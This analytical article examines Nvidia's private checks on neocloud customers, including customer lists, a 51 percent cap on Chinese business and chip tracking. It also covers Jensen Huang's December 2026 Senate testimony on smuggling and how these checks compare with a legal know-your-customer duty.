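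A neocloud in Warsaw that wants 5,000 chips, for example, would have to tell Nvidia who will use them. If it says a Polish bank needs 1,000 and a Brazilian retailer another 1,000, Nvidia could ask who needs the other 3,000. The neocloud may be hoping to find customers later, or it may already have one it does not want to name. In either case, Nvidia can reduce the order or allocate the chips to another buyer. It can also reclaim chips if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule.

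Nvidia can also withhold money. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds. These take effect only if the operator secures financing, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for neoclouds. A neocloud that loses Nvidia's approval could therefore lose both its chips and the financing for its data center.

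Even the 51 percent limit requires operators to check their customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators now have to track the Chinese share of their business, which means deciding which customers are Chinese. The sellers' condition is stricter, because a single Chinese renter would break it.

The reports do not explain what counts as a Chinese customer. BIS looks at where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, but a salesperson might go by the address on the contract. If the Warsaw neocloud lists a Singapore software company as a customer, Nvidia may not learn that a Chinese developer owns the company, or that the company plans to rent the chips to one. A customer who signs up after delivery would not be on the original list.

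Nvidia also has trouble tracking its chips after it sells them. Huang told senators that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can help locate a chip, but a chip's location does not show who is renting it.

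### Huang's testimony about smuggling

On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR called this his first public acknowledgment that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion and that customers monitored themselves carefully.

Inspections can reveal things that a customer list cannot. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's staff visited the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling, and saw servers still in their boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying they "got the impression" that Megaspeed did not want some of the boxes inspected. Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

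Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after Huang's May 2025 remarks, yet he denied diversion again that November. When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him about such statements, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He may have been sincere, since a refused inspection does not prove smuggling. But by November 2025 Nvidia had enough evidence to stop selling to Megaspeed, and he gave no hint of that in public.

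Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his opening statement, he said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought "was diverting or would divert chips to China." Export law is stricter, because a seller who is aware of a high probability of diversion is treated as knowing about it. Nvidia could therefore have honestly believed that a customer was not smuggling and still have ignored warning signs that met the legal test, and the testimony did not settle whether it had.

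He also said that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are." He told the committee that Nvidia had created new compliance and national security posts.

Huang's position on export controls changed less than his account of smuggling. In December 2025 he said he supported the controls but argued that limiting chip performance would only drive Chinese buyers away, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*.

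Senators were not satisfied. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether the country could trust such companies "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

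### How a private check differs from a legal duty

The table compares Nvidia's reported checks with the know-your-customer (KYC) duty that Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024.

| Question | Nvidia's reported checks | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies read the terms? | No published text | Yes, with a chance to comment before they took effect |
| Can a company appeal? | No known procedure | It could have challenged the rule in court, but had no appeal if Commerce revoked an exemption |
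| What is the penalty? | Loss of chips, and possibly financing | A fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction |
| Who has to comply? | Companies that want Nvidia chips | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, whatever chips they use |

A private check can be much faster than a government listing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS added the company to the Entity List. The list is public, but Nvidia did not explain its concerns publicly until the December hearing, so lenders and other suppliers had no earlier public warning from Nvidia.

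Losing access to Nvidia's chips could also hurt a neocloud more than a fine would, and Nvidia does not have to prove anything first. The threat is therefore effective against a dishonest operator, but it leaves an honest one with little protection if Nvidia wrongly suspects it. If an Nvidia salesperson mistakes a Taiwanese customer for a Chinese one, the neocloud has no written definition to point to. The same vagueness lets a salesperson overlook a breach by a valued Nvidia customer. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), it is uncertain whether the limit is mandatory.

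A neocloud that lies to Nvidia about its customers risks losing its chip supply, while one that lies to BIS in a license application can face prosecution.

#### Effects on competition

Nvidia's percentage limit favors large clouds. If the limit counts chips, a company with a million of them could rent 490,000 to Chinese customers, while a neocloud with 1,000 could rent only 490. The large company would also find it easier to replace a Chinese customer it had to turn away.

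Nvidia could also use the customer lists to favor the neoclouds it has backed. It finances some neoclouds and supplies their competitors, and it could learn from the lists which AI developers rent from each company and how much they plan to expand. There is no evidence that it has used the information this way. A government agency that collected the same lists would have no investments in the companies to protect.

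A neocloud that refuses Nvidia's terms can try to buy from AMD, which is not known to have set a similar limit. A law could bind both chipmakers, so that a customer couldn't avoid the limit by switching between them.

### Neoclouds' objections

A Singapore company objected that cloud providers would struggle to comply because it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, according to *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of the Financial Times report. "It will definitely hurt business," the company said of strict enforcement. Udinmwen's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (2026) also quotes this remark.

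The objection is believable in Southeast Asia, where some operators had planned much of their capacity for Chinese clients. Since the BIS rule took effect, owners have put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for sale, many meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers have begun seeking American customers instead.

Prices so far suggest that these operators can find other customers but may have to charge less. The price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent in a month, to $7.19 an hour, a modest drop for a market that had just lost some of its largest buyers. But many existing rentals can continue until February, so more chips may still become available.

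Neocloud shares fell much further. From November 13 to the end of the month, Nebius lost 26.7 percent and CoreWeave 19.9 percent, according to Faisal. Investors were also worried about the AI boom in general and about Huang's resignation, so the new restrictions explain at most part of the fall.

### Why Nvidia began refusing customers

The BIS rule is a good explanation for the sellers' refusal, because a seller that accepts no Chinese renters does not have to work out whether a data center will exceed the license threshold. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on November 17 that Nvidia had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites.

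It is a weaker explanation for the 51 percent limit. Nvidia introduced that limit before BIS released the rule. The company may have expected new controls on rentals, but the two limits do not match. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, more than six times what BIS allows without a license. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 700 to Chinese customers would break Nvidia's limit but stay below the BIS limit.

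Prosecutions gave Nvidia another reason to be careful. Stan puts the Nvidia servers in the Supermicro smuggling case at about $2.5 billion, far more than the $510 million in Warren's letter. But smugglers allegedly moved those servers to China, while the 51 percent limit concerns servers that stay abroad. Prosecutions better explain the customer lists, since a fake data center has no real customers to name. Smuggling was also very profitable. Sputnik reports that in October, a rack of B300s costing about $600,000 on the international market sold for about $2.8 million in China.

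Congress had been pressing Nvidia for months. In a June 4 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren invited Huang to testify about export controls and Nvidia's business in China. He declined and instead offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. The timing of the 51 percent limit fits this pressure better than it fits the November scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, because Nvidia told customers about the limit before the scandal became public. The scandal may have sped up later steps, including the Fleet Intelligence requirement that Nvidia announced three days before the hearing.

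Scarce supply reduced the cost of these limits to Nvidia. In October, Huang called demand from neoclouds "off the charts" (Dina, 2026, *Huang*), so Nvidia could expect to sell many of the refused chips to other customers. But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because Nvidia's chips were already scarce in late 2025, before it had any such limit. The investment bank Jefferies also doubts that Nvidia can replace every lost sale. It estimated that the BIS rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or about 10 to 14 percent of its recent annual rate.

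The customer lists have a commercial purpose too. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported that investors were already worried about how much neoclouds had borrowed and how many of them the market could support. Nvidia has so much money at stake that it has good reason to ask whether a neocloud has real customers, even if none of them is Chinese. Its power to reclaim chips from a data center that is behind schedule serves the same purpose and does little to keep chips out of China.

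The Information also mentions growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027. If one develops, Nvidia can no longer count on another buyer for the chips it refuses to sell, so keeping the 51 percent limit will cost it much more.
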